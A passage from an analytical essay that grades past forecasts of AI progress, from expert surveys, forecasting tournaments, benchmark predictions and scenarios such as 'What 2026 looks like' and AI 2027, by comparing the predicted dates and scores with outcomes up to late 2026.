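The panel's Brier score of 0.21 shows little gain from telling the milestones apart. Someone who knew only that 10 of the 32 milestones would arrive, and gave all 32 a 31 per cent chance, would also have scored 0.21. But that person would have needed to know the total in advance, and the panel deserves credit for nearly predicting it.

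Levermore tested the order separately by shuffling the panel's forecasts among the milestones at random, which gave a score of 0.31. He took this as slight evidence that the experts knew which areas would move fastest. But he shuffled them only once, and the result was worse than the average over all possible shuffles, which is about 0.27. Somewhere between one shuffle in twenty and one in eight would match the panel's 0.21.

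Pairing each of the 10 milestones that had arrived with each of the 22 that had not gives 220 pairs. The panel's medians put 105 pairs in the right order and 57 in the wrong order, and tied on 58, mostly because researchers often answer "ten years". This gives a Kendall rank correlation of 0.22, which suggests the panel had only a weak idea of the order.

These results depend on verdicts that reasonable people dispute. Levermore's own 90 per cent range for the number of milestones achieved was 7 to 15. A few months after ChatGPT came out, he ruled that AI could not yet write a high-school history essay that would get high marks. Reversing that verdict raises the panel's Brier score to about 0.24. He also ruled that AI had not yet beaten professional testers at all Atari games, although in 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 had passed the usual human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard test.

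### The 2022 panel

The blogger Scott Alexander graded the same 2016 medians in *Through a Glass Darkly*, with the help of three judges. He counted six milestones that came sooner than the panel's median and six that came later or were overdue. His table has seven or eight late ones, depending on how one treats a six-month slip, but the errors still don't lean strongly in either direction. Only one milestone, Angry Birds, fell outside the panel's 90 per cent range.

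He then graded the 2022 panel, which did much worse. All nine milestones that had happened came before the panel's median date, and the panel had given eight of them less than a 10 per cent chance of happening so early. Some had happened before the survey. The poker program Pluribus beat top professionals in 2019, and the judges accepted this as good enough to win the World Series of Poker, but the panel didn't expect a program that good until 2027. It also expected AI to write simple Python algorithms in 2025, four years later than the judges dated that milestone.

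Perhaps the researchers assumed that nobody would ask about something already done, and so read the question as harder than it was. Alexander tested this explanation on five milestones that ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey. The researchers had expected them to take 5, 4, 5, 10 and 9 years, similar to their estimates for everything else on the list.

The score of nine early and none late is weaker evidence against the panel than it seems, because Alexander was grading in 2023 and the earliest median on the 2022 list is 2024. Any milestone reached by 2023 had to count as early, and none could yet be late. Stronger evidence is how early the milestones came, and that several had already been reached when the panel was surveyed. The Angry Birds milestone, which had a median of 2024, is now overdue.

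The 2022 panel also did poorly on order. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the researchers expected AI to master the tasks and the actual order. The pair count for 2016, which was calculated differently, was hardly better. The main change between the two surveys was that the dates became much less accurate.

His explanation is that researchers tend to give a number of years that sounds right for the task's difficulty, regardless of when they are asked. Easy tasks get about three years, middling ones five to ten, and very hard ones fifty. If the panel had kept its 2016 dates, the 2022 medians would have matched them. If it had given the same number of years for each task as in 2016, the dates would have moved six years later. The typical date moved three years later, halfway between the two.

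On this account, the 2016 panel was partly lucky. Its habit of answering "five to ten years" happened to fit the period from 2016 to 2023, but the same habit in 2022 produced dates that were years too late. Levermore's test covers only one panel over one period, so it cannot rule this out.

The date for human-level AI did not slip in the same way. Grace and colleagues asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. If respondents had expected the same wait in 2022 as in 2016, the 2022 forecast would have been 2067. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, the forecasts for 21 of the 32 milestones moved earlier and 11 moved later. The average shift was one year earlier, and because a year had also passed, the average wait fell by about two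 years.

### Angry Birds and the Putnam

The errors of order look larger after another three years. This table gives the medians from Alexander's article for six of the milestones, and what had happened with each by December 2026.

| Milestone | 2016 median | 2022 median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best humans at new Angry Birds levels | 2020 | 2024 | no known win |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2021–22 | 2027 | slower than people in 2025 |
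| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Play an unfamiliar computer game like a novice within ten minutes | 2026 | 2032 | not reached |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 2051 | 2027 | 2025 |
| Prove theorems publishable in top journals | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 |

Angry Birds is a phone game in which the player launches birds from a slingshot at pigs in flimsy buildings. The 2016 panel expected AI to reach this milestone second, after poker. The 2022 panel ranked it first, and the 2023 panel ranked it third of 39. But AI does not appear to have beaten the best human players yet.

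The survey asked what a large laboratory could do if it tried, so a forecast hasn't failed just because no such laboratory has attempted the task. This only partly excuses the Angry Birds forecast, because academics have tried hard, and have held an annual contest for Angry Birds programs since 2012. People were still undefeated in 2017, according to TU Dresden's *Sebastian Rudolph wins Angry Birds competition at AI conference*. Wolter, Haase and Kirsch, whose program dominated the contest, wrote in 2023 that programs had not beaten even average players. They blamed the way researchers usually build such programs, which copes badly with a changing physical world.

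The game is harder than it looks, and *DeepPHY* (2025), a set of physics tests for AI models that work from images, includes 34 of its levels. A player has to find the weak point of a structure from a screenshot, predict the bird's flight, and plan the order of shots around what each type of bird can do. The contest shows only that small teams could not manage this by 2020. Whether a leading laboratory could have done so with a year's work is unknown.

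By 2025, robots from several companies could fold shirts, but more slowly than a shop employee. Researchers have certainly put plenty of work into this milestone and the one about unfamiliar games, which the 2016 panel expected AI to reach in 2026. NYU's *Humans Can Still Beat AI at Video Games* describes research by Julian Togelius, who found that people still learn a new game far faster than any AI model.

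In mathematics the panel erred in the opposite direction. On the 2024 Putnam, an annual contest for university students in North America, the best student scored 90 out of 120. In November 2025 a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 118 on the same papers. The 2016 panel had expected this to take 35 years, and it took about nine and a half.

Research mathematics followed within months. Nature reports that an OpenAI chatbot solved an 80-year-old Paul Erdős problem in May 2026, and that in June a jury of specialists published its marks for four AI systems on ten new research-level problems. The survey's wording also requires the machine to think up the theorems itself, and to do so routinely, so a strict grader might wait a little longer before counting the milestone as met. Even so, the 2016 panel's forecast of 50 years was about five times too long.

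Scaling all the predicted waits by the same factor would not fix these forecasts. The panel's predicted wait was too short for Angry Birds, by a factor of at least 2.6, and too long for the Putnam, by a factor of 3.7. Halving every wait would make the mathematics forecasts more accurate and the Angry Birds forecast less accurate, so most of the error is in the shape of the forecasts.

The 2022 panel looks better here than in Alexander's grading. Its forecast for the Putnam was 2027, which was 24 years earlier than the previous forecast and less than two years off the true date. The fore­cast for publishable theorems also moved 29 years earlier, but was still about eleven years too late.

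### The tasks added in 2023

For the 2023 survey, the team wrote seven new tasks that were closer to real work. In each, the AI gets a short description or a specification and must then work without human help. In the preprint of the 2023 results, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) list the tasks the panel thought AI would take longest to achieve, with the expected wait for each.

| Task | Panel's even-odds date | Outcome by December 2026 |
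|---|---|---|
| Build a website that takes payments | by 2028 | reached |
| Fine-tune an open language model | by 2028 | reached |
| Find and patch a security flaw in widely used software | by 2033 | 2025 |
| Replicate a machine-learning study | 2035 | hard to grade |
| Install the wiring in a new house | 2040 | not reached |
| Carry out a machine-learning study and write the paper | 2042 | close |
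| Solve a long-unsolved problem in mathematics | 2050 | 2026 |

Coding agents, AI models that write and run programs on their own, now do the first two jobs. In August 2025, in the final of a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, AI systems found and patched real flaws in open-source software without human help. A research paper by a system from the company Sakana AI passed peer review for a workshop at a leading conference in 2025, seventeen years before the panel's date, though workshops are easier to get into than the conferences themselves.

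The panel was most wrong about mathematics. It expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-unsolved problem, ten years longer than wiring a house. AI solved the Erdős problem in less than three years, and no robot is wiring houses. The panel also got the scale wrong, since every new task that AI has clearly done came before its predicted date. But one wrong pace doesn't explain the errors, because the panel was off by a few years on patching software and by a factor of about ten on mathematics. It is also too early to judge the forecasts fully, because no task in the table is due before 2027. As with Alexander's grading of the 2022 panel, the only errors that can be visible so far are on tasks that AI did early.

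### How much the wording matters

A single median makes the dates look more reliable than they are. In 2016, Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast for this level of AI, which the survey treated as human-level, was 2061. Others were asked the same question about every occupation, and their combined forecast was 2138. The forecasts for tasks and occupations were more than sixty years apart in all three surveys, even though an occupation is more or less a set of tasks and the dates ought to be close.

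Grace and colleagues say they don't know why. The questions differ in small ways. Only the one about tasks told researchers to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the one about occupations came after questions about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon. Alexander suspects that most respondents had no settled view and made up an answer on the spot, so slight changes of wording could change their answers a lot. In 2023, only 7.6 per cent of respondents said they had thought a great deal about when human-level AI would arrive, which gives his view some support.

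Researchers' estimates also depend on whether a survey fixes the years or the probabilities. In 2023, researchers asked to name the year by which human-level AI had an even chance of arriving put it 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities by set years put it 34 years away. Region made a similar difference in 2016, when Grace and colleagues found that researchers who had studied in Asia expected a wait of 30 years and those who had studied in North America expected 74.

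The wording had a smaller and less regular effect on the milestones. Levermore compared the two versions for ten of them and found that the fixed-years version gave later dates for five, the same dates for three and earlier dates for two. But he scored only the fixed-probabilities answers. The official 2016 forecasts, which combine both versions, give 7.2 years for answering simple factual questions and 8.2 for telephone banking, while his table gives 5 and 6. The official waits are longer by a factor of about 1.4, which is nearly as large as the biggest change of pace in his test.

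## How well have forecasters predicted levels a few years ahead?

In the AI Impacts surveys, researchers predicted dates, many of them decades away. Since 2021, participants in other forecasting exercises have predicted levels on a nearer date, such as the best score on a benchmark at the end of the following year. These forecasts can be checked sooner, and they are easier to grade because a leaderboard usually shows the result.

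### Half marks in mathematics

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks over the next four years. One was MATH, a set of competition problems for high-school students, on which the best system then scored about 7 per cent. The forecasters expected 12.7 per cent by June 2022 and about 50 per cent by June 2025. In the last days of June 2022, Google released Minerva, a language model trained on scientific text, which scored 50.3 per cent. The forecasters had expected that level to take nearly four years, but it took less than eleven months, a pace factor of more than four.

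The forecasters did better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They predicted a top score of 57 per cent, and the best model got about 67. On a test of image classifiers using deliberately altered pictures, their forecast was a few points too high.

These misses are easier to compare in odds than in percentage points. On MATH, the forecasters expected the odds of a correct answer to be about 1 to 7, and they turned out to be about even, so the forecast was too low by a factor of seven, or 2.8 doublings. The MMLU forecast was too low by only 0.6 of a doubling. Much of the error was in the shape, because speeding up every forecast by the same factor would have made the one about altered pictures worse and still left a large gap on MATH.

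### Too slow on AI, too fast on climate technology

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament began in June 2022, the month Minerva came out, and ran until October. It had 169 participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, and the others were experts in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. They answered 172 questions, 38 of which had known answers by mid-2025.

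Four of those 38 concerned tests of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's "What did forecasters get right and wrong" gives the average probability each group assigned to what happened. QuALITY tests understanding of long passages. The International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading math contest for high-school students, and AI systems reached its gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
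|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four. The four outcomes depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities together, which gives about 1 in 32,000, treats the outcomes as independent and so overstates how badly the superforecasters did. The Olympiad result surprised both groups most, and progress in mathematics had also surprised Steinhardt's forecasters.

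The tournament's forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in two climate technologies, so they were not too cautious about technology in general. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

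In both fields, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters. That put them closer to the truth on AI and further from it on climate technology, which helps to explain why the two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. The AI experts may have understood their field better, but the same results would follow if specialists simply tend to be more hopeful about what they work on. (Individual forecasters in both groups also did worse than a rule that just extended the current trend.)

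### Five benchmarks in 2025

A forecast for only one year ahead has less room to go wrong. At the end of 2024 the website AI Digest invited people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025, and 421 did. According to Epoch AI, which analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the group expected fast progress. Half expected human-level AI by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10 per cent chance that it would turn out extremely badly. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less.

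They predicted the best scores on five benchmarks. The starting scores below include those of o3, which OpenAI announced soon after the survey opened. The last column gives the error in doublings of the odds, except for RE-Bench, whose scores are not percentages. On RE-Bench, 0 means no improvement on the starting program, and 1 means matching a solution by human experts.

| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Error |
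|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.8 too high |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.5 too low |
| OSWorld (simple jobs on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.8 too low |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | under 0.1 too low |

These forecasts are good, and much better than those of 2021 and 2022. In percentage points, Cybench is the only bad miss. Measuring the errors in odds changes the comparison a little. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was near the top of the scale, so its 7-point error is about as large, in doublings of the odds, as the nearly 13-point error on OSWorld.

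The four errors in the last column can be split in the same way as P's and Q's. The forecasts were slightly low on average, by 0.39 of a doubling, which gives a squared mean of 0.15. The variance of the errors is 0.72, so more than four-fifths of the squared error came from differences between benchmarks. Four benchmarks are too few to say much about which fields the group tended to misjudge, and the result depends heavily on Cybench, which has only 40 tasks.

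The respondents' written reasons help explain some of these differences. Epoch AI thinks that many of those who went too low on Cybench reasoned from how hard the tasks looked instead of extending the existing trend. Some also expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test, in case regulators took notice. Respondents had sensible reasons to predict a high score on SWE-bench Verified, since AI companies compete hard on that benchmark and scores usually climb quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve. Epoch AI is not sure why progress stopped near 81 per cent, when 87 per cent of the problems have been solved by at least one model.

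The RE-Bench result is uncertain. The score of 1.13 comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and two strong models from Anthropic and OpenAI had no score, so the true figure may have been higher. A few respondents predicted more than 1.82, which is about the highest average score the tasks allow.

How accurately people forecast benchmarks over a year did not depend much on their beliefs about the longer run. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 made higher forecasts than the others but were about equally accurate. Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no relation to how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100.

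### Revenue and public concern

The same 421 people were much less accurate about AI's effects outside the laboratory. They expected the combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion.

Part of this miss came from a bad starting point. The survey gave revenue at the end of 2024 as $4.7 billion, using an August figure for OpenAI, but Epoch AI puts the total at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's figure, while actual revenue grew to about 4.8 times the corrected figure. The forecast was too low by a factor of 1.36 because of the starting point and 1.4 because of the growth rate, or 1.9 when multiplied together. The two errors contributed about equally, but only the wrong growth rate would have made the miss larger in later years.

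Respondents overestimated public concern. The survey asked what share of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The share was about 0.4 per cent at the start, respondents expected 2 per cent, and the outcome was about 0.6 per cent. Assuming faster or slower change overall could not have corrected both forecasts, since the revenue forecast was too low by a factor of nearly two and the public concern forecast was too high by a factor of three. Epoch AI suspects that few people thought hard about the public concern forecast and that many chose a small round number.

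Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60 per cent chance that the rating for cybersecurity would rise from low to medium, and a 65 per cent chance that the rating for models acting autonomously would do the same. Both rose. The median respondent gave only a 30 per cent chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high, but it did too. Many had argued that models would not invent truly new threats, but OpenAI's definition of high risk also covered giving meaningful help to people with basic training, and respondents misjudged this less demanding criterion.

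### The expert panel

Most respondents to AI Digest's survey found it through social media or a newsletter. The Forecasting Research Institute, by contrast, chooses the members of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in 2025 and makes new forecasts every month. The panel includes computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers, alongside superforecasters and members of the public.

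In November and December 2025, the panel forecast the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had predicted.

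The miss is less serious than it sounds, because the score comes from only 15 problems. A reader pointed out under the institute's article that GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and that earlier models had solved three between them, with no single model solving more than one. A model with a true success rate of 14 per cent would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in twenty. The question also counts the best result by any model, which makes a high score by luck more likely. The experts' forecasts were probably too low, but 15 problems are too few to show whether they were wrong by one year or by five.

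The panel's forecast for METR's time horizon is based on more tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The survey asked about the 80% horizon, which was then 1.5 hours. For the end of 2026, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours.

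On 8 May, 18 days after the survey opened, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. If the experts assumed steady exponential growth, they expected that level around the beginning of December. The figure was already above the public's forecast and only 20 minutes below the experts', with more than seven months to go. Some of the panel may have seen the new figure before answering, in which case the answers given before it was published were even lower.

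### Twenty per cent by 2030

The panel's most surprising miss was again in mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven problems, the Millennium Prize problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. In August and September 2025, 277 experts forecast the chance that AI would solve one of the remaining six or substantially help to solve one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median forecasts of 10 per cent by 2027, 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040.

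On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), in which one of its internal systems proves that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. The proof comes with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Ten weeks later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, in 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Alpöge found the proof by working with Anthropic's model Claude. A day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its library of mathematics, certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that both the statement and the proof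 are correct.

The first proof alone is not strong evidence against the panel, since an event with a 10 per cent chance should happen one time in ten. Two proofs within ten weeks are stronger evidence. A straight line between the panel's figures for 2030 and 2040 reaches even odds in about 2038, a wait of more than twelve years, but the first proof took one year. The pace factor is therefore about twelve, far higher than for any other forecast here.

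The experts' forecasts varied widely around the median. A quarter of the experts gave at least a 50 per cent chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10 per cent or less. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in all the experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts, and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

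The experts who gave high probabilities often cited a January 2025 remark by the head of Google DeepMind. He said that his company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes, and might do so within a year or a year and a half. He was right about the problem and off by two months on the date, though a rival company solved it first. Those who gave low probabilities pointed out that only one problem had been solved in 25 years. They also thought that Olympiad problems, which a gifted student can solve in an afternoon with known techniques, were a poor guide to research. Some argued that language models could not produce the new concepts these problems needed.

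People with much better information made the same mistake. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI set its model to work on all six remaining Millennium Prize problems on 1 September, a week before it announced the Navier-Stokes proof. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said, "We didn't expect it to solve any."

The low forecasts partly reflect the time the Clay institute takes to award a prize. It waits at least two years after publication, and many of the panel's pessimists gave this as a reason why an award by 2027 or 2030 was almost impossible whatever AI could do. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) notes that nobody had received the money by 3 December, and that OpenAI does not intend to claim it. But the waiting period hardly explains the 20 per cent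 forecast for 2030, since a solution published by 2028 would have left enough time.

The wording of the question matters here, as it did in the surveys. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) asks forecasters on a public website when an AI system will independently solve one of the problems and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. The median forecast from seventeen people was December 2035, with about a one-in-four chance of a date before 2030. Alpöge's proof would not count because he worked on it with Claude, but OpenAI's might once a journal has published it.

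### Ten tasks for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who came third of the 421 in AI Digest's survey, published forecasts for 2025 and 2026 and graded both. For 2025, she was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks, apart from FrontierMath, and her revenue forecast of about $17 billion was far too low. She published her 2026 forecasts that January on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. They included the 24-hour median for METR's 50% horizon, which by early March she thought was clearly too low.

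She also named two tasks in each of five fields. She gave AI about an 80 per cent chance of doing the easier one by the end of the year and about a 20 per cent chance of doing the harder one. In August Planned Obsolescence (2026) published her grades, which she worked out with help from two AI models.

| Field | Easier task (80%) | By mid-August | Harder task (20%) | By mid-August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
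| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | done | Match a top player at the new game Slay the Spire 2 | not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | close | Make a ten-minute film fit for a festival | possible by December |
| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | probably done | Make a ten-hour text game as good as a classic | not done |
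| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | done | Write a paper for a top journal | arguably done |

Her probabilities add up to an expected five of the ten tasks completed by the end of December. By mid-August, AI had clearly done two and arguably two more. She judged mathematics to be well ahead of her forecasts, playing and designing games a bit ahead, and logistics and video roughly on track. Overall, she thought milestones were arriving 30 to 50 per cent faster than she had predicted, a pace factor of 1.3 to 1.5.

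Applying that factor to all five fields would be a mistake. It would speed up the forecast for logistics, where AI agents still lacked the reliability to plan a wedding, and it would not speed up the forecast for mathematics enough. The average also comes from ten tasks that Cotra chose partly because they were easy to specify, and she thinks such tasks are easier than usual for AI.

Her one doubt about mathematics was whether AI could explain its results. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs, but several people told her that the agents could not write the proofs up well enough for a journal. The Riemann proof in November did not resolve her doubt, because Alpöge released it as code, without a conventional paper.

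Cotra's forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, gives another estimate of the overall pace. The best score in January was 154, and she expected 169 by the end of the year. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was in use by early September, scored 169, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November. The best score therefore rose by the 15 points she expected for the year in about two-thirds of the time. That is a pace factor of about 1.5, at the top of the range she had estimated from the ten tasks.

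The comparison assumes that a point on the index meant the same in November as in January. Epoch AI adds benchmarks to the index, and re-estimating the scale can change the scores of models already on it. A shift of a point or two would make little difference to a five-point lead, but it would be enough to change the date when AI reached 169.

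## Did detailed scenarios get the events right and the pace wrong?

A scenario forecast is a dated story about the future. Its writer has to make each event follow from the ones before it, and so commits to an order as well as dates. People in a survey or tournament answer one question at a time, and can date two milestones without considering whether one depends on the other.

Daniel Kokotajlo, founder of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is the lead author of two well-known detailed scenarios. For *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), he wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had come true, wrote a history of 2023 on that basis, and continued to 2026. For *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), he and his coauthors also wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and repeated the process.

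This way of writing tends to make the dates too early. Suppose a story has five steps, each with a 60 per cent chance of taking six months and a 40 per cent chance of taking a year. If the author always writes down the likeliest next step, the story will end after 30 months. But the chance that all five steps go that fast is only about 8 per cent, and the median total is 42 months. Even if the author was right about every step, the scenario would have a pace factor of about 0.7.

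### The world of 2026, written in 2021

Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 of the scenario's predictions for 2022 to 2024.

| Year | Fully correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong | Share fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
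| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

(The original table adds up its last two columns wrongly, as 8 and 6.)

Each year in the story builds on the last, so accuracy should fall over time. It did, but there were few predictions to grade. If the predictions for 2022 and 2024 were equally likely to be right, those for 2022 would still do this much better about one time in nine. The grader also spent only about an hour on the marks, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after hearing from Eli Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors on *AI 2027*.

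Another grader might well have marked some of the predictions differently. The grader listed Kokotajlo's prediction that nobody would train substantially bigger models in 2024 among his most impressive. Collier (2026) counted it as a miss in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview with Kokotajlo, because some companies did train bigger models that year. Kokotajlo's figure for the largest training run of 2024, 5 × 10²⁵ operations, is easier to check. A reader of the evaluation pointed to xAI's Grok-2, at about 3 × 10²⁵. Training compute was growing almost fivefold a year, so the gap equals about four months of growth.

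Kokotajlo's main predictions all came true, in the order he expected and at about the right time. He expected programs that predict text to become chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves while working on a problem, then agents that can use a computer. He expected developers in 2025 to focus less on making models bigger and more on letting them run longer before answering, and he wrote that the age of the AI assistant would dawn in 2026. He told Collier that he had kept asking what the obvious next step was, and that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

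The events around this storyline did much worse.

| Event | Kokotajlo's date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| US-Chinese battle over chip exports | 2024 | 2022 |
| AI that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy well | 2025 | 2022 |
| Chip shortage starts to ease | 2024 | it got worse |
| Rival political camps use separate internets | 2026 | did not happen |

Changing the pace would not have corrected every prediction on this list. A faster story would have got the export controls and Diplomacy right, but it would have ended the chip shortage even sooner and introduced AI assistants too early. Kokotajlo was also right about when agents would arrive but wrong about their training. He expected companies to train language models on games, but they used mathematics, coding and web research. He told Collier that he had not considered how expensive it is for a model to process video games, or how little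 revenue games would bring in.

The evaluation's author had the impression that the technical predictions were more accurate than the social ones. Kokotajlo's biggest social prediction was that AI propaganda and censorship would split the internet by ideology. He now thinks he was probably wrong, partly because technology companies began moderating political speech less than they had in 2021, though he says nobody has good data on how much propaganda there is. The scenario got the pace of AI itself about right, and many of its errors were about what would happen, which is almost the opposite of the fault people usually find in bold forecasts.

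### Sixty-five per cent

*AI 2027*, published on 3 April 2025, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain, which builds AI mainly to speed up its own AI research. By March 2027 OpenBrain has AI that codes better than its best engineers, and by the end of that year it has superintelligence.

The authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for this, but their medians were later. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by one of them, suggests reading AI 2027 as an "80th percentile fast scenario" and mentions that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI ever faster, had already moved to 2028. When the scenario came out, the middle of 2027 was 27 months away and the middle of 2028 was 39 months away. Kokotajlo was therefore expecting a pace factor of about 0.7, so a grade of 0.7 would have matched his forecast.

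In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project describes how it uses a scenario after publishing it. It writes a detailed trajectory, waits, and checks whether events are roughly on track or going in a different direction entirely. If they are on track, it estimates how fast reality is moving compared with the story and stretches or shrinks the remaining dates to match. Checking the direction tests the scenario's shape. Adjusting the dates treats any remaining error as one of scale, which works for a forecaster like P but fails for one like Q.

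The best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified was 72 per cent at the start, and AI 2027 predicted 85 by the middle of 2025. The actual best was 74.5, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The best score rose by 2.5 points instead of 13, so the simplest pace factor is 0.19. Measured in odds, the gain was 0.18 of a doubling instead of 1.14, a factor of 0.16. But the benchmark has only 500 problems, so the gain was about a dozen problems, and solving five more would have raised the simple factor to 0.27.

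In February 2026 the authors combined their results for everything they could measure up to the end of 2025 and concluded that progress was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. For example, agents that run errands on a computer had appeared but had struggled to find many users, and coding agents had begun to change how programmers work.

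They then lengthened the scenario's timeline. In the scenario, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence fills 2027, from 21 to 33 months after publication. They divided both figures by 0.65 to get 32 and 51 months, which puts the takeoff between about December 2027 and the middle of 2029. Because they also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, they moved the takeoff later still, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

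*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside check from the previous autumn, was more favorable. It reports that everything predicted to happen by August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September. Progress predicted to take five months took six, a pace factor of 0.83, although these were the easiest predictions to get right.

The authors graded their own predictions again in August 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put progress at 70 to 90 per cent of the predicted pace, depending on what is included and how it is averaged, and used 75 per cent as a working figure. At that pace, automated coding would arrive in the middle of 2027.

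Progress ran at 0.75 times the scenario's pace, so the scenario was too fast by a factor of 1.33. This was a smaller error than in Ajeya Cotra's forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which was too slow by a factor of 1.5. The scenario was also unusual in being too fast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared many forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected slower progress than occurred. For the most part, only the leaders of AI companies had been too optimistic, and only slightly.

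### One scenario, several speeds

The pace factors for *AI 2027* differed widely between indicators, so the scenario was not uniformly too fast. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months after the leading company's did in the scenario. Growth in computing power was mostly on pace, but coding scores were far behind.

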